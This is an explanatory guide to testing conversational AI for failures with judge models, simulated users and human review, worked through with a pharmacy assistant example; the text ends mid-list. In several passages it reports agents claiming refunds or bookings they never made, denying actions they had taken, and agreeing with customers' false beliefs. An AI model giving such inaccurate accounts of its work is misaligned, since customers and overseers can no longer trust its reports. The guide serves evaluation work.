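# Choosing how to evaluate failures in conversational AI: judge models, simulated users and human review

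## What is tested, and who or what does the testing

Conversational AI systems are programs that converse with people in text or speech, such as customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, and many can also take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Developers look for failures both before and after release, mostly with three methods. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user, so that a test conversation can run without a person. Human review is grading by people, who may be lay raters, experts or the users themselves.

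People still do much of the grading. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners whose AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) were in use or on trial. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checking, 52% on judge models and 42% on rule-based checks, and 39% paired a judge with human checking. The sample is small and probably leans towards the researchers' own networks, but *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also describes product teams that depend heavily on human judgment, though they hope to automate evaluation.

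An online pharmacy's support assistant might answer questions about medicines, look up orders and issue refunds. It could state a wrong dose, leave out a warning, promise a refund and never make it, mishandle a message from a suicidal customer, agree with a customer's false belief (such as that antibiotics cure colds), or be rude. To find these failures, the pharmacy has to choose where its test conversations will come from and who or what will grade them. A simulated user can supply the conversations but does not grade them. Developers often treat the two choices as one, partly because a language model can fill either role and partly because toolkits bundle the roles. *ChatChecker* (2025), for example, combines a simulated user with a model that rates the dialogue.

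### Where the conversations come from

The obvious source of test conversations is the log of real ones. A transcript, the full record of a conversation including any tool calls, preserves what customers ask and how they phrase it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out two drawbacks: problems reach users before the developer knows about them, and the log doesn't mark which answers were right. Logs also contain only past versions' answers, so if the pharmacy wants to know how next week's version will handle refunds, last month's transcripts can supply the customers' questions but not the new version's replies.

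So developers replay the questions as a script. This works well for a single question but badly for longer conversations. Suppose a scripted customer asks for a refund and then writes "the second one", because the old version of the chatbot had asked which of two orders they meant. A new version that asks for a postcode first will get "the second one" as the postcode. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe the same problem in replayed conversations with business chatbots at Meta. Melnyk and Sangameswaran (2025), in *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation*, say that Google added simulated users to its kit for building agents for roughly the same reason, because hand-written tests broke at the slightest change in the agent's behaviour. *SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that even when a script does not break,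 pre-written messages tend to make conversations shallow and unnatural.

A simulated user is a language model that writes the customer's side of a conversation and can adapt to the assistant's replies. The developer gives it a goal, some facts and a manner. For the pharmacy, the model might be told to play a short-tempered customer whose hay-fever tablets arrived crushed, whose order number is 4471 and who wants a refund. The simulated customer opens with "my tablets turned up as powder, I want a refund". The assistant asks for the order number, receives it, apologises and promises the money within five days. The conversation ends there, but it still has to be evaluated.

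The simulator needs its own rules. Luo and Gao's simulator answers the assistant's questions only from the facts it has, raises the customer's remaining requests one at a time, and stops once it has raised them all. It sees the assistant's replies but not its hidden instructions or reasoning. Most importantly, it must raise every request from the original conversation and add no new ones, because a fluent simulator that drifts off the task can make the assistant look better or worse than it is. How closely such models resemble real customers is a separate question and harder to answer.

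Finally, a developer can recruit people to play the customer. According to *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025), testers of text systems can be recruited through crowdsourcing, while testers of spoken systems have traditionally come to a lab. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home. Everyone then named the conditions that might be involved and chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Because the participants were not ill, no one was harmed, but they also did not feel the urgency of a real emergency. Real people give the most natural conversations, but tests with them are harder to scale and repeat, according to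 *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025).

### Who or what grades them

The cheapest grader is usually a program. An outcome check tests what really happened: the assistant promised a refund on order 4471, so the program looks in the payments database for one. Someone reading only the messages that the customer saw would find a polite and competent exchange, whether or not the money ever moved. The benchmark τ-bench grades in this way. A model plays the customer, and, as *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) describes the scoring, the test compares the final state of the database with a known correct one, which means that a simulated user can do its whole job without a judge model anywhere in the test. (*Enjoy Your Talk* does use a judge, for open-ended personal support where there is no database to consult, and keeps it separate from both the simulator and the system under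 test.)

Programs are fast and repeatable, but they reject good answers in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that one of its models first scored 42% on a benchmark whose grader, among other faults, rejected "96.12" because it did not match "96.124991…". After researchers repaired the test and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

A judge model copes better with varied wording. Suppose a customer asks how often they can take their 500 mg paracetamol tablets, and the assistant replies "two tablets every three hours". The pharmacy's judge prompt might be:

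> You will receive a conversation between a customer and a pharmacy's support assistant, and the leaflet for the medicine they discuss. Decide only whether the assistant gives a dose that the leaflet does not allow. Ignore tone and spelling. Return two fields: "verdict" (pass, fail or unknown) and "reason" (one sentence, citing the line of the leaflet you relied on).

And the result:

> "verdict": "fail", "reason": "The assistant allows two tablets every three hours; the leaflet requires at least four hours between doses."

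The leaflet matters as much as the instructions. It is the source material, meaning whatever the answer had to be consistent with, and without it the judge has only what it learned in training. The "unknown" option follows advice from Anthropic, which also recommends a separate judge for each quality being graded.

Real judge prompts start out much like this and then grow. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) prints one from the bank Nubank that checks whether the assistant collected a full delivery address before sending a replacement card. The judge returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, with a short explanation. The first version of the prompt had about 12 lines. An automatic optimiser produced a version with about 80, many of them covering cases where the check does not apply, such as a customer who wants no new card or confirms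 the address on file.

The results of human review depend on who does the reviewing. Suppose a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy's assistant for something for a sore back. The assistant suggests ibuprofen, gives the correct dose and wishes them a quick recovery. A lay rater could easily pass this reply, since it is friendly and the dose matches the leaflet. A pharmacist would fail it, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding and the assistant gave no warning. Lay raters are probably good enough for judging rudeness, and customers may be better, though few leave feedback and those who do are not typical. When two graders disagree, someone has to adjudicate, or settle the case with a second review. In Luo and Gao's system, a judge model and a person grade each sampled conversation without the person seeing the model's verdict, and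 a stronger reviewer decides the disagreements.

Changing the users or the grader can change the result. Bean and colleagues kept their scoring standard fixed and replaced the recruited people with simulated patients who consulted the same chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for the real participants. Luo and Gao varied the grader. On one Meta assistant, a judge model working alone recognised 53.8% of the conversations in which the assistant had completed the customer's task, and was right about 66.7% of those it marked as complete. Human reviewers recognised 73.1% but were right about only 51.3% of those they marked as complete. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, so the exact gaps should be given little weight, but a team that switched graders could easily mistake the difference in scores for a change in its assistant.

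### Measuring the grader

Graders therefore need testing too. Suppose pharmacists have established that 100 of the pharmacy's 1,000 conversations lack a warning they needed. A judge model flags 120 conversations, 70 of them correctly.

| | Real failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Judge does not flag it | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

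The base rate, or share of conversations that contain the failure, is 10%. Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real failures, here 70 of 120, or 58%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable conversations that it flags, here 50 of 900, or 5.6%. A pharmacy worried about harm to customers will look first at the 30 missing warnings that the judge missed, while a manager who pays pharmacists to read every flagged conversation will care more about the 50 false alarms.

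Judge and pharmacists agree on 70 + 850 conversations, which is 92%. That sounds excellent, but consider a judge that never flags anything. It agrees with the pharmacists on all 900 acceptable conversations, so its agreement is 90%, and it has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

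κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the table flags 12% of conversations, and the pharmacists fail 10%. If their verdicts were independent, both would fail 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of conversations and both would pass 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%, for a chance agreement of 80.4%. Observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.59. For the judge that never flags anything, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

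One judge that Gupta and colleagues tried gave every test case the same verdict, and its kappa with a second judge was zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on a standard set of conversations, and raw agreement exceeded kappa by more than 33 percentage points for all of them.

One weakness of kappa is that it changes with the base rate. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which two examiners ruled "breeding yes" or "breeding no" on 60 eyes and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. If the 53 agreements had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77. The same thing happens in the pharmacy example if missing warnings become rarer. If only 10 conversations in 1,000 contain the failure, a judge with the same recall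 and false-alarm rate as before finds 7 of them and raises about 55 false alarms. Agreement rises to 94%, but precision drops to 11% and kappa to 0.18.

For this reason *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing between judges when the true answers are known. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not change merely because failures become rarer. Luo and Gao subtract the false-alarm rate from recall and call the result the net detection rate. It is 0.64 for the judge in the table (0.70 − 0.056) at either base rate, and zero for any judge whose flags carry no information. Kappa is still useful for measuring how consistently two people apply the same instructions when there is no agreed truth.

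None of these figures is more trustworthy than the column headed "real failure", which in practice records somebody's verdict. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error, and warns that the human verdicts developers use to check a judge may themselves be invalid. The judge that never flags anything is perfectly reliable but not valid, and the same is true of one that fails every short answer. If the pharmacy assistant's short answers are the ones that lack warnings, the second judge will score well until the assistant starts including warnings in short answers.

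Developers can use an invalid evaluation for a long time without noticing. Luo and Gao describe a panel of judges that had been in production for more than a year, with acceptable figures for each component, before anyone compared its verdicts on live traffic with independently audited ones. The panel's net detection rate was −0.022 for failures that were the assistant's own fault rather than the result of gaps in the information a business had supplied.

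## Listing the failures and the evidence that would reveal each

Recall and false-alarm rates mean little until a team has decided what counts as a failure. Many teams skip that decision and use a toolkit's ready-made judges for "helpfulness" or "hallucination". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects that this automates "someone else's taxonomy", and Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write grading criteria before looking at any data. A helpfulness judge would probably give the pharmacy's assistant good marks, but it would not reveal that the assistant warns about interactions only when a customer uses a drug's brand name, not its generic name.

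### Reading conversations and complaints

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure adapted from qualitative research. Someone who knows the subject, here a pharmacist, reads at least 30 conversations and writes a free-form note on what went wrong in each. Noting the first failure is usually enough, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. The pharmacist then sorts the notes into groups and counts them. A model can then search the remaining conversations for likely repeats, which the pharmacist accepts or rejects. The pharmacist stops reading when new conversations no longer add a kind of failure or change an existing one. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied conversations.

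If a model does all the sorting, the team can miss a problem. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". If a model files those complaints under "performance issues", the team may never notice that they are about slow replies. The paper recommends letting a model propose groupings only after a person has annotated 30 to 50 conversations, and then reviewing the proposals.

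A hundred conversations will show most of the common failures but not how often the rare ones happen. If one conversation in 200 contains a message from a suicidal customer, a random sample of 100 will include none about 61% of the time. The pharmacy therefore has to add rare and serious failures to its list from other sources, such as incident reports and its pharmacists' experience.

Complaints can also reveal failures. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends turning entries in the bug tracker and support queue into test cases. It advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because teams often put off testing when they think they need hundreds. A small test can detect the large effects that early changes to a system tend to have, but a mature product needs more tasks and harder ones.

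But most failures may never produce a complaint. The customer on warfarin who gets a friendly recommendation of ibuprofen, for example, has no apparent reason to complain. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% of the failures were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. The 79% is probably too high for a support assistant, because most of the conversations consist of one question and one answer, so the user has no turn in which to object. Among longer conversations the figure was 50%. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the questions from the single-question conversations, failures were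 much rarer, but the large majority were still invisible.

### Definitions that two experts would apply alike

A group of notes becomes a failure class once its definition is precise enough for two informed people to agree on whether a conversation contains the failure. Anthropic similarly says that a good task is one on which two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict. "Gives bad advice about medicines" is too vague to pass this test, but "gives a dose or interval that the current leaflet does not allow for this customer" would probably pass.

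*PRISM* (2026), which evaluated 35 conversational agents in businesses, has some good examples of failure classes. One is the skipped tool call, as when an agent carries on without running the authentication check. Another is doing steps in the wrong order, as when an agent asks why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether they can. A reviewer who has the written procedure can identify either failure without much judgement.

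To test whether a definition works, two or more experts label the same conversations separately and compare their labels. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 runs by AI research agents and revised the categories until they agreed. They agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the written report, than on failures of judgement. The pharmacy should likewise expect more agreement on wrong doses than on failures such as insufficient sympathy. If two pharmacists disagree about whether the assistant should mention alcohol to everyone who asks about paracetamol, a third could outvote one of them, but the definition would be no clearer for the next case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats such disagreement as evidence about the list of failures, which is usually more useful than settling it by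 a vote.

The test set also needs conversations in which the behaviour would be wrong. When Anthropic built tests of web search for its chatbot, it included questions that the model should answer without searching, because testing only questions that need a search rewards a model that searches for everything. If the pharmacy tests only conversations that call for a warning, an assistant that pastes every warning into every reply will get full marks.

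### What the evaluator has to see

The team adds to each definition the evidence a competent evaluator would need to recognise the failure. The reply and the messages before it are usually enough to identify rudeness. To identify a wrong dose, the evaluator needs the medicine's leaflet. To identify a breach of refund policy, they need the policy, which is often in the assistant's hidden instructions, and a standard judge prompt does not include those. Other failures can be recognised only from a database, the steps the assistant took or the user's own account of how things went, and some only by someone with expert knowledge.

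An evaluator without the right evidence can still produce verdicts that look credible. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent refunded the right amount but skipped the eligibility check, so the customer received the same reply. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs whose reply was unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the fault-free versions of those runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of the faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.

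Even so, that judge mostly missed false promises in the reply itself, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order" when no subscription existed. Of four invented sentences, it caught one every time and the other three once in 42 attempts. The desk was artificial and the model small, so the exact rates will not apply elsewhere, but the result shows that an evaluator can miss a failure even when it is in the text it is checking.

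Even a full transcript, including tool calls, may not be enough to reveal some failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service agents that announced a refund or a booking when the database showed otherwise. Across five judge models and five prompts, no judge that read the transcripts scored above 0.65 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because the judges took a confident closing message as proof of completion. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a judge at about the level of chance on τ-bench, where success depends on the database and can't be determined from the transcript. Agents also make the opposite error. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), banking agents told some customers that they had not carried out an action when they had, which a reviewer who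 saw only the transcript would record as a correct refusal.

The user may also know something that is not in the transcript. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to submit ChatGPT conversations with notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone. One student rated a conversation with 16 follow-up exchanges 4 out of 5, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Nothing in the conversation revealed this, and a good rating evidently does not mean that the task succeeded. Ojewale and colleagues report that most of the 45 failures in 194 conversations were recognisable only with the note. This is partly because they counted a conversation as a failure only if the note or the rating indicated one.

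### What a judge loses without the source material

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. On seven public datasets, it varied whether the judge's prompt included the material that the answer had to respect, such as retrieved passages, a news article or an instruction, and kept the judge and the rest of the prompt the same. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages did not settle the question. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it saw only this answer, but when its prompt included the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

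The clearest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable items that the judge leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. Their net detection rate (recall minus the false-alarm rate) was 0.13–0.17 without the document and 0.55–0.59 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but paying more did not make up for the missing document. The pharmacy should therefore give the judge the leaflet before it pays for a better model.

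How much the source helps varies a lot. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. It also has to be the right source. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages that belonged to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Giving the judge only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of the recall with slightly more false alarms. For the pharmacy, the leaflet's section on dosage may therefore work nearly as well as the whole leaflet, but the leaflet for the wrong medicine could cause many more false alarms.

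Many teams already have a reference answer, a correct answer written in advance, which they could give the judge instead of the source material. It is reasonable evidence for questions with a single correct answer, such as "how many of these can I take in a day?", but poor evidence for open-ended ones, such as "what can I do about a sore back?" On questions with a single correct answer, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference and 0.852 with the source material. On news summaries, it scored 0.769 with the article, 0.618 with the article plus a correct human-written summary, and 0.552 with the summary alone, which is no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither. False alarms caused the drop, because a good summary can include a true sentence that the reference omits, and the judge then treats that sentence as unsupported.

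Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system acts on a judge's reports of problems. A model read the reports and revised its own answers. On two of the three datasets, a program scored the revised answers (on question answering, an entailment model helped). For comparison, they told the model to revise with no report in one case, and in another gave it an accurate report based on the known requirements or answers.

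| After one round of revision | Instructions: requirements met | Questions: answers correct | Arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Accurate report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the uninformed judge's reports led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331 that it had already met, and further rounds made things worse. This judge was not given the instruction, which is more extreme than most real set-ups. But when it was given the user's request and lacked only the detailed requirements, as it might if those were in the assistant's hidden instructions, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. The other two datasets give weaker support,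 because the loss on question answering was about the same as from revising with no report, and the loss on arithmetic was within the noise. A team that wants its assistant to correct itself automatically should at least compare the results of using the judge's reports with the results of simply telling the assistant to revise.

All three researchers work at a company, Hosho. They started from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and privately recorded 83 testable claims before the runs. They tested 81 of these, and 32 met the standard they had set. Their theory did less well than their experiments, and most of its quantitative predictions failed. The comparison with and without the document deserves the most weight because its labels came with the dataset.

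### When the source material has gaps

The pharmacy might give its judge a register of current leaflets that misses last month's revision. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this situation in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. For 48 such replacements, they wrote answers that cited the outdated document. Every judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. With a correct register, the judges caught nearly all the outdated citations, as a simple lookup would have.

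Then Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from the register, so that 24 outdated documents appeared to be in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 errors from the texts alone, but caught only 1 with the faulty register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0, mostly without mentioning the conflict. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the judges' performance. A warning that the register was incomplete brought the first three judges back to 22, 23 and 17, but Gemma only to 5. With the warning, false alarms on documents that were still valid also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of 48, after raising none with the register and no warning.

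This evidence comes from one collection of documents and a small number of errors, but the test is easy to repeat. The pharmacy can delete some entries from its own register and check whether the judge still flags a superseded leaflet. If it doesn't, the judge adds nothing to the register on those cases.

### Choosing the method

Anthropic compares three kinds of grader. Programs are cheap, objective and easy to debug, but they are brittle, as the rejected "96.12" showed, and handle nuance badly. Judge models can grade open-ended replies in large volumes, but they cost more than programs, can give different verdicts on the same case, and need calibration against people. Human review is the standard for quality, but it is slow, expensive and often dependent on scarce experts. Anthropic advises using programs where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the other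 graders. This is practical advice from a company that sells models rather than an experimental finding, but it fits the evidence above reasonably well.

With the evidence written down for each failure class, the pharmacy can ask four questions in order:

1. Can a program check what happened? If so, use an outcome check, even if a judge could give a plausible opinion.
2. If not, does the evidence fit in a prompt? If so, use a judge model, and give it that evidence.
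3. Does the failure take several turns to appear? If so, use a simulated user to produce the conversations for whichever grader fits.
4. Is the standard itself a matter of expertise or experience? If so, use people, at least until they have written down a standard that someone else could apply.

One failure can need more than one kind of check. In Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer, a program checks that the refund went through and that the assistant verified the customer's identity, while a judge model checks for empathy and a clear explanation.

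It is harder to decide how much a program should check the steps the assistant took. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced and not the path it took, because agents find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the user better. But a check on the final database would pass the refund in Mohammadi's experiment that was issued without an eligibility check. A sensible compromise is to require only the few steps that policy or law demands, such as verifying identity, and leave the rest to the assistant.

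Applied to the six pharmacy failures, the order gives something like this:

| Failure | Working definition | What the evaluator must see | Source of conversations | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The reply gives a dose or interval that the leaflet does not allow for this customer | The reply, the current leaflet, any age or condition the customer mentioned | Real questions, replayed | Judge model with the leaflet; pharmacists check a sample |
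| Missing warning | The reply omits a warning that the customer's medicines or conditions call for | The whole conversation, the leaflet, a list of interactions, a pharmacist's knowledge | Real logs; simulated users who mention warfarin early and ask about back pain later | Pharmacists first; a judge model for the warnings they have listed |
| Refund promised but not made | The assistant promises a refund and the payments database contains none by the deadline | The promise and the database | Simulated users with test accounts; real logs | Program |
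| Suicidal message mishandled | The assistant departs from a response protocol written by clinicians | The whole conversation, the protocol, clinical judgement | Cases written by clinicians; simulated users; real incidents | Clinicians; a judge model to find cases for them to read |
| Agreement with a false belief | The assistant endorses a false claim, or drops a correct answer when the customer pushes back | The whole conversation and the correct fact | Simulated users who persist | Judge model with the fact supplied |
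| Rudeness | Customers would find the reply disrespectful | The exchange and, where available, the customer's reaction | Real logs | Customers or lay raters; a judge model for volume |

The refund row is harder to check in real logs than in a test with a simulated customer. In the test, the expected contents of the database are set in advance, so a program can check them. In real logs, a judge model has to recognise that "you'll see the money by Friday" is a promise before a program can look for the payment.

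The grader for missing warnings will probably change over time. At first, only a pharmacist can say which warnings a customer on warfarin needed. Each time the pharmacists agree on a case, they can add it to the list of interactions, and a judge model with that list can grade the familiar combinations. The pharmacists can then review conversations about medicines not yet on the list, where the judge is most likely to pass a bad answer.

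## Building a judge model and testing it before use

A judge model does at least part of the grading for five of the pharmacy's six failures. Writing a judge prompt takes little time, but the team then has to find out whether the judge works, and it has to do this separately for each failure class. For wrong doses, the steps would be:

| Step | What it guards against | What a team sees if it skips the step |
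|---|---|---|
| One failure class per judge, with a pass-or-fail question | One quality affecting the verdict on another | Friendly replies with wrong doses pass more often than curt ones |
| Written criteria with borderline examples | A judge that answers a slightly different question | Errors pile up in one kind of conversation, and a better model repeats them |
| Pharmacists' verdicts, given without sight of the judge's | People going along with the model | The judge agrees with a pharmacist more than two pharmacists agree with each other |
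| Separate conversations for tuning and for testing | Luck, and prompts that fit only the cases at hand | Good figures fall as soon as new conversations arrive |
| Recall, false-alarm rate and kappa on the test set | High agreement that conceals missed failures | Customers report wrong doses that the judge passed |
| Repeated runs, some with slight changes of wording | Verdicts that depend on chance or phrasing | The failure rate moves although the conversations are the same |
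| A retest when the judge or the assistant changes | Error rates that no longer apply | Scores jump and nobody can say which of the two changed |

### Writing the question

Judges that grade several qualities at once tend to mix them up. A 2025 position paper by Chehbouni and colleagues cites work in which models confused fluency with relevance and applied definitions of criteria that differed from those in the prompt. People show a similar bias, called the halo effect, when a good impression of one quality raises their marks for others. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had their judges grade one criterion per request. Their main conclusions were unchanged when they put whole checklists in a single request, and separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Grading one failure at a time is therefore more a cheap precaution than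 a proven way to improve accuracy. It also makes the judge easier to test and repair, because each prompt has its own recall and false-alarm rate.

Scales cause a different problem, because a low mark can mean either a poor answer or a strict judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges mark the advice that two small models gave to dental hygiene students, mostly on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. One model's average mark for correctness ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while no judge put the two models more than 0.04 apart. One judge also returned values between the steps 8% of the time. With a pass-or-fail question, a strict judge raises false alarms and a lenient one misses failures, and a team can count both.

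The exact wording of the judge's question matters. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, a 2026 paper, examined a system in which several AI agents worked together. The judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts as a hallucination, even when an agent was only reporting another agent's mistake. Three capable judge models reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the same way, so a better model would not have helped.

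The pharmacy could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its judge flags replies that "contain a dose the leaflet does not allow", and the assistant writes, "You said you take two tablets every three hours. That is too often." The judge would flag this reply even though it is correct and useful. An assistant that got better at correcting customers would quote more wrong doses, and so would appear to get worse. The criterion should be "recommends or accepts a dose the leaflet does not allow", and the prompt should include this reply as a borderline example that passes. A borderline example that fails might be a reply that gives the correct adult dose to a customer who has mentioned being eleven.

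### Verdicts to test the judge against

The pharmacists and the judge have to answer the same question from the same evidence. Researchers often neglect this. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human grades. The human graders had a definition of fluency. In one paper the judge got no definition, in another it got one the researchers had made up, and in the third it got the original plus a confused remark about "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. All three papers compared the judge's marks with the same human grades.

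The pharmacists should also work without seeing the judge's verdicts, since a fluent explanation from the judge could easily sway them. DeShong and colleagues propose this for a final stage that they have not yet carried out. They would check whether the judge agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, rather than set a fixed pass mark. That is a sensible standard, because human agreement can be quite low. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers and reached the same verdict on 66.5% of them, a kappa of 0.48. It would be unreasonable to require a kappa of 0.8 from a judge on that task. Two pharmacists with a leaflet in front of them should agree much more often, and if they don't, the definition probably needs work.

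The team then splits the conversations into two parts. It can look at one part as often as it likes while improving the prompt, and it leaves the other alone until the end. Suppose it tries ten prompts, each of which would catch 70% of wrong doses in the long run, and scores them all on the same 20 failures. If the prompts' scores vary independently, the best of the ten will catch about 17, or 85%. The team would then choose that prompt and believe it catches 85% of wrong doses. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist of 45 questions for people who build judges, asks which models and prompts a team tried, whether it changed its criteria along the way, and why it stopped. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a private test set, partly because a judge's training data may have included their answers.

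The test set needs enough failures to measure recall. If a judge catches 35 of 50, the 95% confidence interval still runs from 56% to 81%. At a base rate of 10%, a random sample would have to include 500 conversations to supply those 50 failures, so most teams will add known failures from the past. Recall and the false-alarm rate remain meaningful if the added failures resemble those in live conversations. Precision and kappa don't carry over, because both depend on the base rate, though the team can still compare the judge's kappa with that of two pharmacists on the same set. (To estimate how often the assistant fails in live use, it has to correct for the judge's errors with a further sample of human verdicts.)

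A single error rate doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was known. Where a point was missing, the answer often had a similar sentence that made a different point. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was wrong on only 4.7% of the lines, but nearly all its errors were lenient. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. A judge with the same error rates that checked for missing warnings would rarely give the pharmacists false alarms, but it would miss about one omission in ten. The errors were also concentrated, with 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team can find what to rewrite by listing errors line by line.

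### What agreement and stability conceal

The largest recent test of judges, *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers on three public benchmarks. In MT-Bench, people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer. The gap between raw agreement and kappa mentioned earlier, 33 to 41 percentage points across judges, was measured on MT-Bench. The average gap was 39 points there, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

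The paper reports 85% raw agreement but a kappa of about 0.48, and it attributes the gap to agreement by chance. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is about one third, so 85% raw agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. Most of the gap more likely arises because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which are probably the hardest to judge. It is therefore worth checking which cases an agreement figure excludes before relying on it.

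Rankings of judges changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Part of this is noise. The kappas of all 21 judges on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so tiny differences change a judge's rank. The range on JudgeBench is wider, from 0.27 to 0.88. A model's place in a public ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect wrong doses.

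Stable verdicts can also mislead, because a judge may keep repeating the same mistake. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested for this, so it almost always repeated its verdict on the same pair of answers. But when the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time.

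The paper ends with a minimum protocol for testing a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, next to raw agreement.
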